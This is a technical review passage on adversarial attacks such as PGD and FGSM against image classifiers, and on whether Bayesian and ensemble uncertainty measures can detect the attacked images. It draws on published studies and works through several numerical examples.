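Training changes a network's weights to lower the loss on given images. PGD keeps the weights fixed and changes the image to raise the loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\operatorname{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

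where $x$ is the original image, $x^t$ the image after $t$ steps, $y$ the correct label, $\theta$ the weights and $L$ the usual loss, $-\ln p_y$. The procedure is as follows:

1. Add a random amount between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ to every pixel value. This is the starting point.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives the direction in which each value should move to raise the loss.
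3. Keep only the sign of each component, and move every value by the step size $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project the result back into the perturbation budget: any value more than $\varepsilon$ from its original returns to the nearest value that is within $\varepsilon$. This is the operation $\Pi$.
5. Clip the values to the valid range, normally 0 to 255, and go back to step 2.

With a budget of 8, a pixel value that was originally 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. If it starts at 103, the step size is 2 and the gradient stays positive, it moves to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection reduces to 108. A value that was originally 250 could reach 258 under the same budget, but clipping limits it to 255.

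Taking the sign of the gradient moves every pixel value by the same amount, however small its gradient, and the small changes add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. If a logit were a linear function of them, with an average absolute weight of 0.05 when pixels run from 0 to 1, a budget of 8/255 could change that logit by 4.8.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is a version of PGD that takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the original image. The basic iterative method takes many small steps, like PGD, but starts from the original image instead of a random point nearby. A *targeted* version of any of these attacks lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class instead of raising it for the correct one.

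### Budget, step size and number of steps

The budget limits how far the attack can go. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran a targeted 100-step attack on two CIFAR-10 networks. One had ordinary training and the other had adversarial training, which uses PGD images as training examples. Their accuracy fell as the budget grew:

| Budget | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
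|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

The same budget is thus overwhelming for one network and moderate for another. At a budget of 1/255, the ordinary network still classified 66.5% of the images correctly.

The step size and number of steps determine how well the attack uses its budget. A pixel value that starts at one edge of the budget must move $2\varepsilon$ to reach the other, so an attack with too few small steps can't reach the whole range. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network against PGD with seven steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. FGSM reduced this network's accuracy from 87.3% to 56.1%, seven PGD steps reduced it to 50.0%, and twenty to 45.8%. Crawford and colleagues used 100 steps of a tenth of the budget each, which is more than enough to cross the range.

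More steps bring diminishing returns because the loss soon levels off. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers. A single run is therefore a good indication of what PGD can do to an image, provided it continues until the loss levels off.

Some attacks stop earlier. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) point out in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* that the basic iterative method can stop as soon as the predicted class changes or continue well beyond that point. Both versions count as successful, but they produce very different images for an uncertainty test. Images from the first version lie just across the decision boundary, where the classifier gives two classes almost equal probability.

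### Attacking an averaged prediction

A Bayesian model averages the predictions of several weight samples, so an attack on the whole model has to raise the loss of the average. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, derive the gradient. With $T$ samples, where sample $i$ gives the correct class probability $p_i(y)$, it is

$$\nabla_x L(\bar p, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i\,\nabla_x L(p_i, y), \qquad w_i = \frac{p_i(y)}{\sum_j p_j(y)}$$

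The result is a weighted average of the samples' gradients, with the most weight on samples that still favour the correct class. If one sample gives that class 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, their weights are 0.9 and 0.1, so the next step mostly pushes the first sample away from the correct class. This tends to remove the disagreement that mutual information measures, although the samples could still end up favouring different wrong classes.

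Weighting all the gradients equally is simpler, and Rawat and colleagues found that uncertainty behaved similarly under both methods. Both require a gradient from every sample at each step, so attacking an ensemble of ten networks takes about ten times as much computation as attacking one.

To save computation, Schweighofer and colleagues attacked a single network and then measured the uncertainty of an ensemble on the resulting images. They expected an attack on the ensemble average to give fairly similar results, since adversarial images often transfer between models with similar architectures. This seems doubtful for mutual information, because an attack on one network does not optimize the image to make the other networks agree with it.

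### Transferring images from another model

An experimenter can attack the model under test directly (a white-box attack) or make the images on a different network and transfer them. Transferred attacks are usually weaker. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues classified 50.0% of images correctly when seven-step PGD used its own gradients, and 64.2% when the images were made with a separately trained copy. When the copy had ordinary training, accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 87.3% on unmodified images.

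Transfer makes comparisons simpler because all methods are tested on the same images. White-box attacks give each method its own set of positives, so a method can score better because its images are easier to detect. Rawat and colleagues made FGSM images on a separate network for this reason in one of their experiments. The drawback is that a transferred image may not fool the model at all, and low uncertainty about it may then be appropriate. If the images come from one of the models in the comparison, the attack is also stronger against that model than against the others.

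### Why a high loss often means low entropy

In this example, a classifier has three classes, and the first is correct. An attack moves its logits from the top row of this table to the bottom row, passing a point where the first two are equal.

| Logits | Probabilities | Loss | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2, 0) | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| (3, 3, 0) | 0.49, 0.49, 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
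| (0, 9, 1) | 0.0001, 0.9995, 0.0003 | 9.0 | 0.004 |

The loss rises throughout the attack, but entropy rises only until the image reaches the decision boundary, then falls sharply. An attack that stops near (3, 3, 0) gives the image higher entropy than the original, while one that continues to (0, 9, 1) reduces the entropy to about a hundredth of the original's. Most clean photographs would then rank as more uncertain than the attacked image.

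With two classes, a sufficiently high loss always means low entropy, because whatever probability the correct class loses goes to the only other class. With more classes, several wrong classes can share that probability, so entropy can stay high. For example, the logits (0, 9, 9) give a loss of 9.7, higher than that of (0, 9, 1), but an entropy of 0.69.

PGD tends not to end at such a tie, because of how the loss depends on the logits. The derivative of the loss with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's probability, $p_k$. For the correct class it is $p_y - 1$. At (4, 2, 0), the derivatives are −0.13, 0.12 and 0.02, so raising the second logit increases the loss about seven times as fast as raising the third. At the boundary the ratio is 20. PGD therefore tends to raise the logit of the leading wrong class the most, which widens its lead over the other wrong class. This is only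 a tendency, because PGD changes pixels, and the effect on the logits depends on the network.

The push also continues once the classifier is wrong. At (0, 9, 1), the first two derivatives are almost exactly −1 and 1, much larger than at the start. The budget and the number of steps limit how confident the error becomes, but the loss does not.

Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, describe low entropy as a side effect of changing the predicted class in this way. Their experiments with photographs of cats and dogs supported this, as predictive entropy under iterative attacks was mostly lower on adversarial images than on the others. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) similarly notes that entropy rises towards the decision boundary and is lowest away from it.

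Experiments also show the difference between weak and strong attacks. Schweighofer and colleagues ran FGSM and PGD with the same budget, 8/255. FGSM raised the attacked network's entropy, while PGD lowered it. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of attack on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, measuring attack strength by the loss each attack reached. Attacks that reached a higher loss tended to produce lower entropy. Loss is a more sensible measure of strength here than budget, because attacks with a small budget can still have a strong effect. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025), 100-step attacks with a budget of only 1/255 lowered both accuracy and entropy on most of 16 datasets. They were run on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text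 descriptions.

Low entropy on PGD images results from the loss that PGD maximises, and an attacker could choose a different loss. Schweighofer and colleagues note that an attack could include a constraint that keeps the network's entropy close to its value on the original image, so unusually low entropy is not a reliable sign of an attack either.

### Mutual information under attack

Mutual information has an advantage over entropy if the weight samples respond differently to the attack. Suppose a model has two weight samples that give logits (4, 2, 0) and (3, 2, 0) for the original image.

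| Situation | Sample A | Sample B | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | (4, 2, 0) | (3, 2, 0) | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Attack fools only A | (0, 9, 1) | (3, 2, 0) | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Attack fools both | (0, 9, 1) | (0, 9, 1) | 0.004 | 0 |

When the attack fools only sample A, mutual information rises nearly twentyfold, while predictive entropy rises by about a fifth. When it fools both samples in the same way, mutual information falls to zero, below its value for the original image. Smith and Gal show that, in general, mutual information can never exceed predictive entropy, because the mean entropy of the samples cannot be negative. An attack that makes the averaged prediction very confident therefore also makes mutual information low.

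Schweighofer and colleagues' single-network attack resembles the middle row. PGD lowered the entropy of the attacked network but slightly raised the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, and measures of disagreement separated the images best. Such results show how an ensemble responds to an attack on one network, and they could change considerably if the attack used the whole ensemble's gradient.

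How often an ensemble resists an attack on one network depends on the attack's budget. Crawford and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network, kept only the attacks that fooled it, and compared the predictions of four other networks, trained the same way, on the original and attacked images. At a budget of 1/255, the averaged prediction of the other four barely changed for 64.3% of the images. The share was 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. The study did not measure mutual information, so it is unclear how often the four agreed on the wrong class at the larger budgets and how often they disagreed with each other.

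### Whether adversarial images are out of distribution

The benchmark treats high uncertainty as the right response to a PGD image. Researchers disagree about whether such images are OOD, and the right response depends partly on the answer.

Some researchers argue that adversarial images lie outside the thin surface, or manifold, that natural images are thought to fill in the space of all possible pixel combinations. Feinman and colleagues reason that moving along this surface from one class to another changes what the image shows. An adversarial change alters the prediction but not what the image shows, so they conclude that it must move the image off the surface. When they tracked handwritten digits during an attack, the images moved away from training examples of the correct class and towards those of the wrong one, at least in the network's last hidden layer. Li and Gal drew the same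 conclusion about their adversarial digits.

On this view, an ideal score would be high for every PGD image, mutual information should be the best choice, and a low AP would mean that the approximation to the posterior is poor. Smith and Gal argue similarly that dropout explores only one region of plausible weights and so misses some of the uncertainty. But even Feinman and colleagues describe a case that would be hard to detect, where the image lies just off the wrong class's part of the manifold and far from the decision boundary. A strong attack would probably end roughly there.

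The argument also assumes that the classifier is right everywhere on the manifold. A network with 94% test accuracy is wrong on 6% of ordinary photographs, all of which lie on the manifold. A small move along the manifold could therefore turn a correctly classified image into a misclassified one without changing what it shows. The result is called an *on-manifold* adversarial image. One way to look for such images is to search the inputs of a generative model, so that every candidate is an image the model can produce. An ideal classifier would classify these images correctly. If a classifier can't, its uncertainty should reflect the chance of an error, but there is no reason for it to treat the image as off the manifold.

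The two kinds are hard to tell apart because nobody has an exact description of the manifold. Smith and Gal approximated it with an autoencoder, a network that compresses images to a few numbers and reconstructs them. They blended 3,000 pairs of digits from different classes in two ways. Blending the compressed versions gave plausible but ambiguous digits, while averaging the pixels gave two digits laid over each other. Predictive entropy was high for both, but mutual information was higher for the pixel averages. This is good evidence that mutual information can be higher for unnatural images, though blended digits are not adversarial ones. The approximation was also imperfect, since a search of the autoencoder's compressed space turned up a meaningless shape that the classifier confidently labelled a 2. Even an image from a generative model may therefore be off the true manifold.

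Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue instead, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, that photographs contain *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the class in new images but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but a network is trained only to lower its loss, so it can learn them as well as visible features such as ears and tails. On this account, an attack adds patterns that are real evidence for the wrong class.

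Their main experiment tested this. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a network assigned it to another class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the new training set looked entirely mislabelled. A fresh network trained on it still classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly when the new labels were random. When all images of a class received the same wrong label, which made their visible content consistently misleading, accuracy was still 43.7%. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gave 95.3%. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in normal photographs.

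This also explains transfer, since separately trained networks can learn the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the relabelled images, and those that learned most from them were also the most vulnerable to adversarial images transferred from the original network.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, low mutual information on PGD images may not be a fault of the Bayesian approximation. Even with a very good approximation, samples that have all learned the same predictive patterns should agree. The image contains evidence for two classes, so its predictive entropy should ideally be high. An image with real features could still be OOD, because a photograph with the visible features of a dog and strong hidden features of a cat may almost never occur naturally. But a classifier that has learned to rely on the hidden features may be unable to detect the unusual combination.

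Non-robust features don't account for every attack. Crawford and colleagues use the term *adversarial bugs* for images that exploit a blind spot in one network. They made some by fooling one network while keeping an ensemble's prediction unchanged. A new network trained on these images, with random new labels, reached only 11.3% accuracy on the ordinary test set, against 62.0% with standard PGD images. Small random crops, rotations and colour changes restored the original prediction for 85.7% of the bugs, compared with 4.5% of standard PGD images. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

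The evidence is consistent with adversarial images exploiting a mixture of bugs and shared features that changes with the perturbation budget. Crawford and colleagues found that small perturbations often exploited bugs that other networks don't share, which disagreement between networks can expose, while large ones mostly used features that other networks had also learned. A single AP for "adversarial images" depends on this mixture, so it is not a general measure of how well a model recognises unfamiliar data.

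### Failed attacks and noise controls

PGD does not always fool the classifier, so experimenters have to decide whether to keep the failed images. If they do, some positives are images that the classifier still gets right, and an uncertainty score loses AP when it is low for those images, even though a low score is reasonable. This especially affects robust models. For the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, half the positives would be failures under their seven-step PGD attack.

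Removing failed attacks makes the test set depend on the model and changes the prevalence of adversarial images. If half the attacks in a balanced test fail and the experimenter drops them, chance AP falls from 0.50 to 0.33 and the lowest possible AP from 0.31 to 0.19. Smith and Gal reported results both ways, and for one single-step attack the choice changed the AUROC of mutual information from 0.53 to 0.49, which is below chance. Schweighofer and colleagues removed failures and also restricted the negatives to photographs that the network classified correctly. This makes sense for isolating the effect of an attack, but it removes the real images on which a classifier is most likely to be uncertain, so the detection task may be easier than in practice.

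To test whether the score responds to the attack or to any change in the pixels, experimenters add random noise to the clean images, matching the size of the attack's changes. Rawat and colleagues evaluated noisy digits separately and found that uncertainty rose with the amount of noise much as it did with the strength of an FGSM attack, though accuracy fell far more slowly with noise. They took the similar rise in uncertainty as a sign that Bayesian networks treat both kinds of image as far from the training data.

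Feinman and colleagues, and Smith and Gal, instead counted noisy images as negatives along with the clean ones, so a detector has to tell an attack from harmless noise. That makes sense for a security system but fits poorly with the off-manifold argument. Random noise also moves an image off the manifold, so even a perfect measure of distance from the manifold would be high for noisy images, which would count as false positives. Adding 10,000 noisy negatives to a balanced test of 20,000 images also lowers chance AP from 0.50 to 0.33.

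Noise drawn uniformly between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ has the same maximum change per pixel as PGD, but it is usually smaller overall because PGD's signed steps tend to push values to the edges of the budget. For a CIFAR-10 image with pixels from 0 to 1 and a budget of 8/255, uniform noise has a typical total (Euclidean) length of 1.00, while a perturbation with every value at the edge has a length of 1.74. Adding or subtracting the full $\varepsilon$ at random for each value gives a closer match. If PGD is compared with uniform noise, a detector could appear to recognise attacks when it is only responding to PGD's larger perturbation.

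## What studies found when uncertainty was used to detect adversarial images

The first studies reported that uncertainty could separate adversarial images from ordinary ones fairly well. Later studies, which ran stronger attacks and corrected errors in earlier code, often found detection worse than chance. Some detection scores are still very high, including AUROCs near 1 for PGD on ImageNet, but they depend on the uncertainty measure and the attack used.

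### Early results

Feinman and colleagues built their 2017 detector from a variance and a density estimate. To get the variance, they ran each image through a dropout network 50 times, measured how much each class's output varied between passes, and averaged the results over the classes. The density estimate is high when the image lies close to training images of the predicted class in the network's last hidden layer. It was meant to catch images far from the predicted class, and the variance was meant to catch images that the density estimate would miss.

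A logistic regression, a simple classifier fitted to labelled examples, combined the two numbers. It reached an AUROC of 0.926 on handwritten digits and between 0.85 and 0.93 on a range of tasks, with clean and noisy images as negatives. These figures don't show how well uncertainty works alone. The regression could also learn from its examples whether high or low variance indicated an adversarial image, whereas ranking images by uncertainty alone fixes that choice in advance.

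Smith and Gal (2018) used only dropout uncertainty and argued that mutual information could help detect even iterative attacks on photographs of cats and dogs. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) re-examined the code and found three errors.

The first problem involved batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values. It uses averages over the current batch of images during training, but should use fixed averages at test time. The code left batch normalisation in training mode at test time and processed clean, adversarial and noisy images separately, so an image's uncertainty could depend on which group it was in.

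The second error corrupted the noisy images, which counted as negatives. Their pixel values ranged from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This erased most of their content and made them look alike. The network had very low epistemic uncertainty about them, so they were easy to rank below the attacked images.

The third error weakened the attack. The attack software applied a softmax to outputs that were already probabilities. If a two-class network outputs 0.99 and 0.01, a second softmax turns them into 0.73 and 0.27, so the attack uses a distorted loss.

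After fixing these errors, Feng and colleagues rejected more and more of the most uncertain images and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy stayed flat or fell, whereas it would have risen if a working detector had rejected the attacked images first. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. Smith and Gal had also found in the original experiment that iterative attacks mostly lower entropy, and the corrected results are still consistent with that finding.

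Doubts about Bayesian detectors had appeared early. According to Feng and colleagues, Carlini and Wagner broke the 2017 detector within the year. In 2018, Grosse and colleagues showed that an attack could fool both the predictions and the uncertainty of a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model that averages over functions instead of network weights. The encouraging results of Rawat and colleagues came only from single-step attacks on handwritten digits.

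### How detection changes with attack strength

The clearest measurements of attack strength come from Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation*. They tested Dirichlet-based models, which estimate epistemic uncertainty in a single pass. Instead of one set of class probabilities, such a model outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$ for each class. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which is a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of class $k$ is

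$$\bar p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_j \alpha_j$$

With two classes, the outputs (1, 1) and (100, 100) both predict 50% for each class. The first gives every split between the classes equal probability, while the second puts nearly all the probability on splits close to even. The study's main uncertainty score, differential entropy, is higher for the first.

The study covered four models. PostNet estimates the density of the training data, PriorNet trains on additional OOD data, DDNet imitates an ensemble, and EvNet learns the Dirichlet distribution directly from the labels. Kopetzki and colleagues mixed unmodified inputs with PGD versions and calculated AUPR, the area that AP estimates. They measured attack strength by the radius, which limits the total Euclidean length of the perturbation. The results for PostNet, averaged over five training runs, were:

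| Radius | Accuracy on attacked digits | AUPR, digits | Accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 | AUPR, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.2% | 0.577 | 73.5% | 0.634 |
| 0.2 | 98.8% | 0.663 | 51.7% | 0.669 |
| 0.5 | 96.8% | 0.834 | 13.2% | 0.421 |
| 1.0 | 89.6% | 0.905 | 2.2% | 0.329 |
| 2.0 | 53.8% | 0.790 | 0.8% | 0.316 |
| 4.0 | 13.0% | 0.501 | 0.3% | 0.312 |

On both datasets, detection improves and then gets worse as the attack radius grows, as expected if uncertainty peaks near the decision boundary and falls beyond it. On digits, PostNet scored best at a radius where it still classified nine in ten attacked images correctly, so it was best at detecting attacks that mostly failed. On CIFAR-10, the score was close to the AP floor once the attack nearly always succeeded.

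The other models followed the same pattern on CIFAR-10. At radius 4, DDNet scored 0.314, PriorNet 0.354 and EvNet 0.425. But on digits, DDNet still scored 0.863 at that radius, although it classified only 0.2% of the attacked images correctly. A successful attack therefore doesn't always lower uncertainty, and results on digits don't reliably predict results on photographs.

Several of the study's lowest scores come from Segment, a dataset in which each entry describes a small area of an image by 18 measurements. DDNet scored 0.308 there at radii 2 and 4. The Segment test set has about 330 entries, and the lowest possible AP for 330 positives and 330 negatives is also 0.308. For Sensorless Drive, a dataset of motor measurements with about 8,500 test entries, the lowest reported score and the lowest possible AP are both 0.307. These matches imply that the classes were equal in size and that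 nearly every attacked input ranked as less uncertain than nearly every clean one.

Kopetzki and colleagues describe the attacked inputs as the positives, but another of their results suggests that they calculated the scores with the unattacked inputs as the positives. That result comes from a test that ranked wrong predictions against correct ones. PostNet misclassified 99.7% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images at radius 4, so AUPR would have been at least 0.98 if wrong predictions were the positives, but the reported value is 0.003. If the detection test used the same reversed labels, its chance level and floor would not change, because the classes are equal in size, but intermediate scores would differ somewhat from AP with attacked images as positives.

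Single-step attacks were much easier to detect. With FGSM at radius 4, the four models scored between 0.625 and 0.765 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.312 to 0.425 for PGD. FGSM was also less effective, as PriorNet still classified 46.8% of the attacked images correctly.

On CIFAR-10, the choice of uncertainty score made little difference to three of the models but a large difference to PostNet, whose AUPR at radius 4 was 0.312 with differential entropy and 0.807 with mutual information. On digits at radius 1, differential entropy did much better than mutual information, both for PostNet (0.905 against 0.545) and for EvNet (0.759 against 0.429). Kopetzki and colleagues conclude that none of the models can detect PGD attacks with any of the uncertainty measures. That seems slightly too strong given PostNet's 0.807, but someone choosing a score from the results on digits at radius 1 would not have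 chosen mutual information, the score that produced that result.

Training the models on adversarial inputs made their classifications more robust but did not improve detection. Kopetzki and colleagues argue that robust classification is a better goal than detection. People still recognise a photograph after a tiny perturbation, so an ideal model would classify it correctly with its usual confidence, and its AP for detecting perturbed images would therefore be near chance.

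### LiBRe and the choice of uncertainty score

*LiBRe* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2021), whose lead author also led BayesAdapter, presents a detector that produced some of the highest published scores. It starts from a trained network and replaces the last few layers with 20 copies of them, which share all the earlier layers. For ImageNet, it used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, and copied the last block. The copies start with the trained weights and diverge during six more passes through the training data, in which each image in a batch is assigned to a random copy. The result resembles a deep ensemble but takes little more computation to run than a single network. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 76.2%, compared with 76.1% for the original network.

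LiBRe's uncertainty score is the *feature variance*. If $z_t$ is the list of numbers that copy $t$ produces just before the final classification layer, and $\bar z$ is the average over the $T$ copies, the score is

$$U(x)=\frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert z_t-\bar z\rVert^2$$

Like mutual information, this measures disagreement, but it does so before the softmax.

The other main part of LiBRe is uncertainty regularisation. During the extra training, Deng and colleagues add uniform random noise to the training images and reward the model when two randomly chosen copies of it produce different features for the same noisy image. The reward stops growing once the squared distance between the features reaches 0.5, because ordinary images usually have a feature variance below that. The training uses no adversarial images. The justification is that uniform noise can in principle produce any change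 within its budget, including every adversarial one. In practice, random noise across the many thousands of pixel values in an ImageNet photograph will almost never resemble an attack, so the method works only if the high uncertainty learned on noisy images extends to adversarial ones.

Kong, Sun and Zhang (2020) had used noise in a similar way in *SDE-Net*. Their model adds randomness to its internal calculations, and a separate small network sets the amount. They trained that network to set a low amount for ordinary images and a high amount for images with Gaussian noise, which stood in for OOD data.

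Deng and colleagues tested LiBRe with ten attacks, using a budget of 16/255 and 20 steps for the iterative ones. They attacked the averaged prediction of each Bayesian model and reported AUROC. They compared LiBRe with MC dropout and two variational networks, one fully Bayesian and one Bayesian only in its last layers. All three used feature variance, and none had the noise training.

| Method | PGD, white-box | PGD, transferred | Lowest of ten white-box attacks |
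|---|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | 1.000 | 0.660 | 0.577 |
| Variational, all layers | 0.992 | 0.241 | 0.102 |
| Variational, last layers | 0.943 | 0.125 | 0.021 |
| LiBRe | 0.994 | 1.000 | 0.983 |

All four methods score very well on white-box PGD, and MC dropout scores highest. The first three had their lowest scores on single-step attacks and on an attack that randomly transforms the image at each step. Their PGD scores also dropped sharply when the images were generated using a different network, ResNet-152. Deng and colleagues argue that the worst case matters much more than the average when assessing robustness. This seems right for security, since an attacker can choose the attack that the detector handles worst.

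These results reverse the pattern in the Dirichlet models, where weaker attacks were easier to detect. One plausible explanation is that white-box iterative attacks push the hidden features far outside their usual range, where the weight samples produce very different features even though they all predict the same wrong class. Single-step and transferred attacks may change the features less.

Replacing feature variance with *softmax variance*, the variance of the class probabilities, restores the earlier pattern. The AUROCs for the MC dropout network were:

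| Uncertainty score | Single-step (FGSM) | Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack | PGD | Randomly transformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature variance | 0.607 | 0.980 | 1.000 | 0.628 |
| Softmax variance | 0.759 | 0.013 | 0.049 | 0.752 |

The same network can thus detect PGD images perfectly or rank them almost entirely the wrong way round, depending only on where in the network one measures disagreement. If every sample gives the wrong class a probability close to 1, the probabilities hardly vary, even when the features vary a lot. Switching to softmax variance lowered LiBRe's own AUROC on PGD from 0.994 to 0.361. Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to information that the final layer discards because it doesn't help with classification. Predictive entropy and mutual information also use only the class probabilities, so the AUROC of 0.994 is weak evidence of how LiBRe would do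 in a test that uses either of them.

The noise training accounts for much of LiBRe's advantage in the worst case. When Deng and colleagues added it to the variational network with Bayesian last layers, the AUROC for FGSM rose from 0.029 to 0.990, and the AUROC was at least 0.921 for all four attacks they tried. The ensemble design still helped, particularly against Carlini and Wagner's attack, where LiBRe scored 0.985.

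LiBRe's training rewards high uncertainty on noisy images, with a noise budget that varies between 8/255 and 32/255 and so covers the test budget of 16/255. Its near-perfect scores may therefore show that it detects perturbations in general, including harmless ones. If the negatives included noisy images, as in the tests by Feinman and colleagues, LiBRe would probably do much worse.

### Half-clean test sets in *Attacking Bayes*

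Besides checking older code, Feng and colleagues tested whether Bayesian networks detect attacks without special training. They compared MC dropout, Bayes by Backprop and FSVI, a newer variational method that works with the functions a network computes instead of its weights, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a sampling method that comes closer to the true posterior than the usual approximations. HMC is slow and practical only for small networks, so they applied it to one with about 100,000 parameters.

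Each test set was half clean and half attacked, and the detector rejected images in order of predictive entropy. The summary score was average selective accuracy, the classifier's accuracy on the images that remain, averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. Suppose that the classifier gets every clean image right and every attacked image wrong. If the detector rejects all attacked images first, accuracy on the rest is $0.5/(1-r)$ after it has rejected a share $r$ of the images, up to one half. The average over all rejection rates is then

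$$\frac{1+\ln 2}{2} \approx 84.7\%$$

Rejecting all clean images first gives a score of $(1-\ln 2)/2$, or 15.3%, and random rejection gives 50%. Feng and colleagues state the range as 12.5% to 87.5%, which would be correct if accuracy changed linearly. Because the exact minimum is 15.3% rather than 12.5%, their lowest scores are even closer to the worst possible score than they appear.

| Dataset and method | FGSM | PGD | Attack that also targets uncertainty |
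|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| Digits, MC dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| Digits, FSVI | 88.5% | 38.8% | 17.5% |
| Clothing, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| Clothing, MC dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, MC dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop | 82.4% | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| CIFAR-10, FSVI | 85.2% | 20.8% | 20.1% |

Plain PGD, which does not account for uncertainty, made most of the detectors much worse than random rejection. On CIFAR-10, PGD reduced accuracy to about 5%, so those scores mainly measure how well the detectors rank the images. The FGSM column is harder to interpret because the CIFAR-10 networks still classified 26% to 44% of the FGSM images correctly. Accepting those images raises selective accuracy even if the detector does not distinguish them from clean images.

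Only HMC on handwritten digits stayed above 50% under PGD. HMC also did better than the approximate methods on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, but scored slightly below 50% there. These results give some support to the idea that crude approximations of the posterior explain part of the failure. They don't show that exact Bayesian inference would solve the problem, and nobody knows how HMC would do on a network large enough for ImageNet.

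Feng and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to half of the test images, with a standard deviation equal to the attack budget. Scores on these sets were almost the same as on clean images, at 99% or more on CIFAR-10. Noise of a similar size left the classifiers accurate, so the damage from the attacks came from the direction of the perturbation.

### Reversing the score

If attacked images reliably have low uncertainty, a detector could flag images with low uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues tried this on PGD images they had made by attacking one network of an ensemble. They calculated AUROC twice, first assuming that adversarial images were more uncertain than clean ones and then assuming the opposite. The attacked network's own entropy was far worse than random under the first assumption and the best of all the scores under the second.

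The second result usefully describes what PGD did, but it doesn't fairly measure detection, because choosing the direction relied on knowing that the images came from a successful PGD attack. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the result does not provide a defence. Reversing a ranking changes its AUROC from $A$ to $1-A$, so anyone who picks the better direction after seeing the results always scores at least 0.5, even with a useless detector.

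The right direction also changes with the attack. In the LiBRe experiments, reversing the softmax variance of MC dropout would raise its AUROC for PGD from 0.049 to 0.951, but lower it for FGSM from 0.759 to 0.241. It would also make the detector accept unfamiliar images with high uncertainty. A fair test could choose the direction using separate images, then apply it to attacks not used to choose it. A detector could also flag both unusually high and unusually low values, but this would cause more false alarms.

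Schweighofer and colleagues also found that, with the usual direction kept, the best measure depended on the attack. Measures of disagreement did best for PGD but unexpectedly poorly for FGSM, where the entropy of the ensemble's averaged prediction and closely related measures worked best. An experimenter who tests many scores on one attack and reports the best one therefore has a milder version of the same problem.

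### Fixed test sets and attackers who know the detector

Most of these tests used PGD images optimized only to raise the classification loss. An attacker who knows about the detector can also optimize the images to keep uncertainty low. In tests by Feng and colleagues, such attacks lowered selective accuracy in nine of eleven combinations of dataset and method. The largest drop was for FSVI on digits, from 38.8% to 17.5%. The change on CIFAR-10 was small because plain PGD had already brought the scores near the minimum.

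A low AP on a fixed set of PGD images shows that the detector fails even against an attack that wasn't designed to evade it, while a high AP shows only that the score responds to those images, not that it would catch someone trying to evade it. LiBRe's worst result, an AUROC of 0.983, has the same limitation, because all ten attacks targeted the model's predictions and none targeted the feature variance.

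Feng and colleagues also cite Florian Tramèr's theoretical result that a reliable detector of adversarial images could be used to build a robust classifier, though the method needs an impractical amount of computation. Robust classification has remained difficult for a decade, so a claim of near-perfect detection deserves as much scrutiny as a claim of near-perfect robustness.

Fixed sets of adversarial images are still reasonable for studying how uncertainty responds to a known change. They take little compute, and using transferred images keeps the comparison between methods simple. Supporting a claim about security requires adaptive attacks.

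### Perturbing OOD images so that they pass as normal

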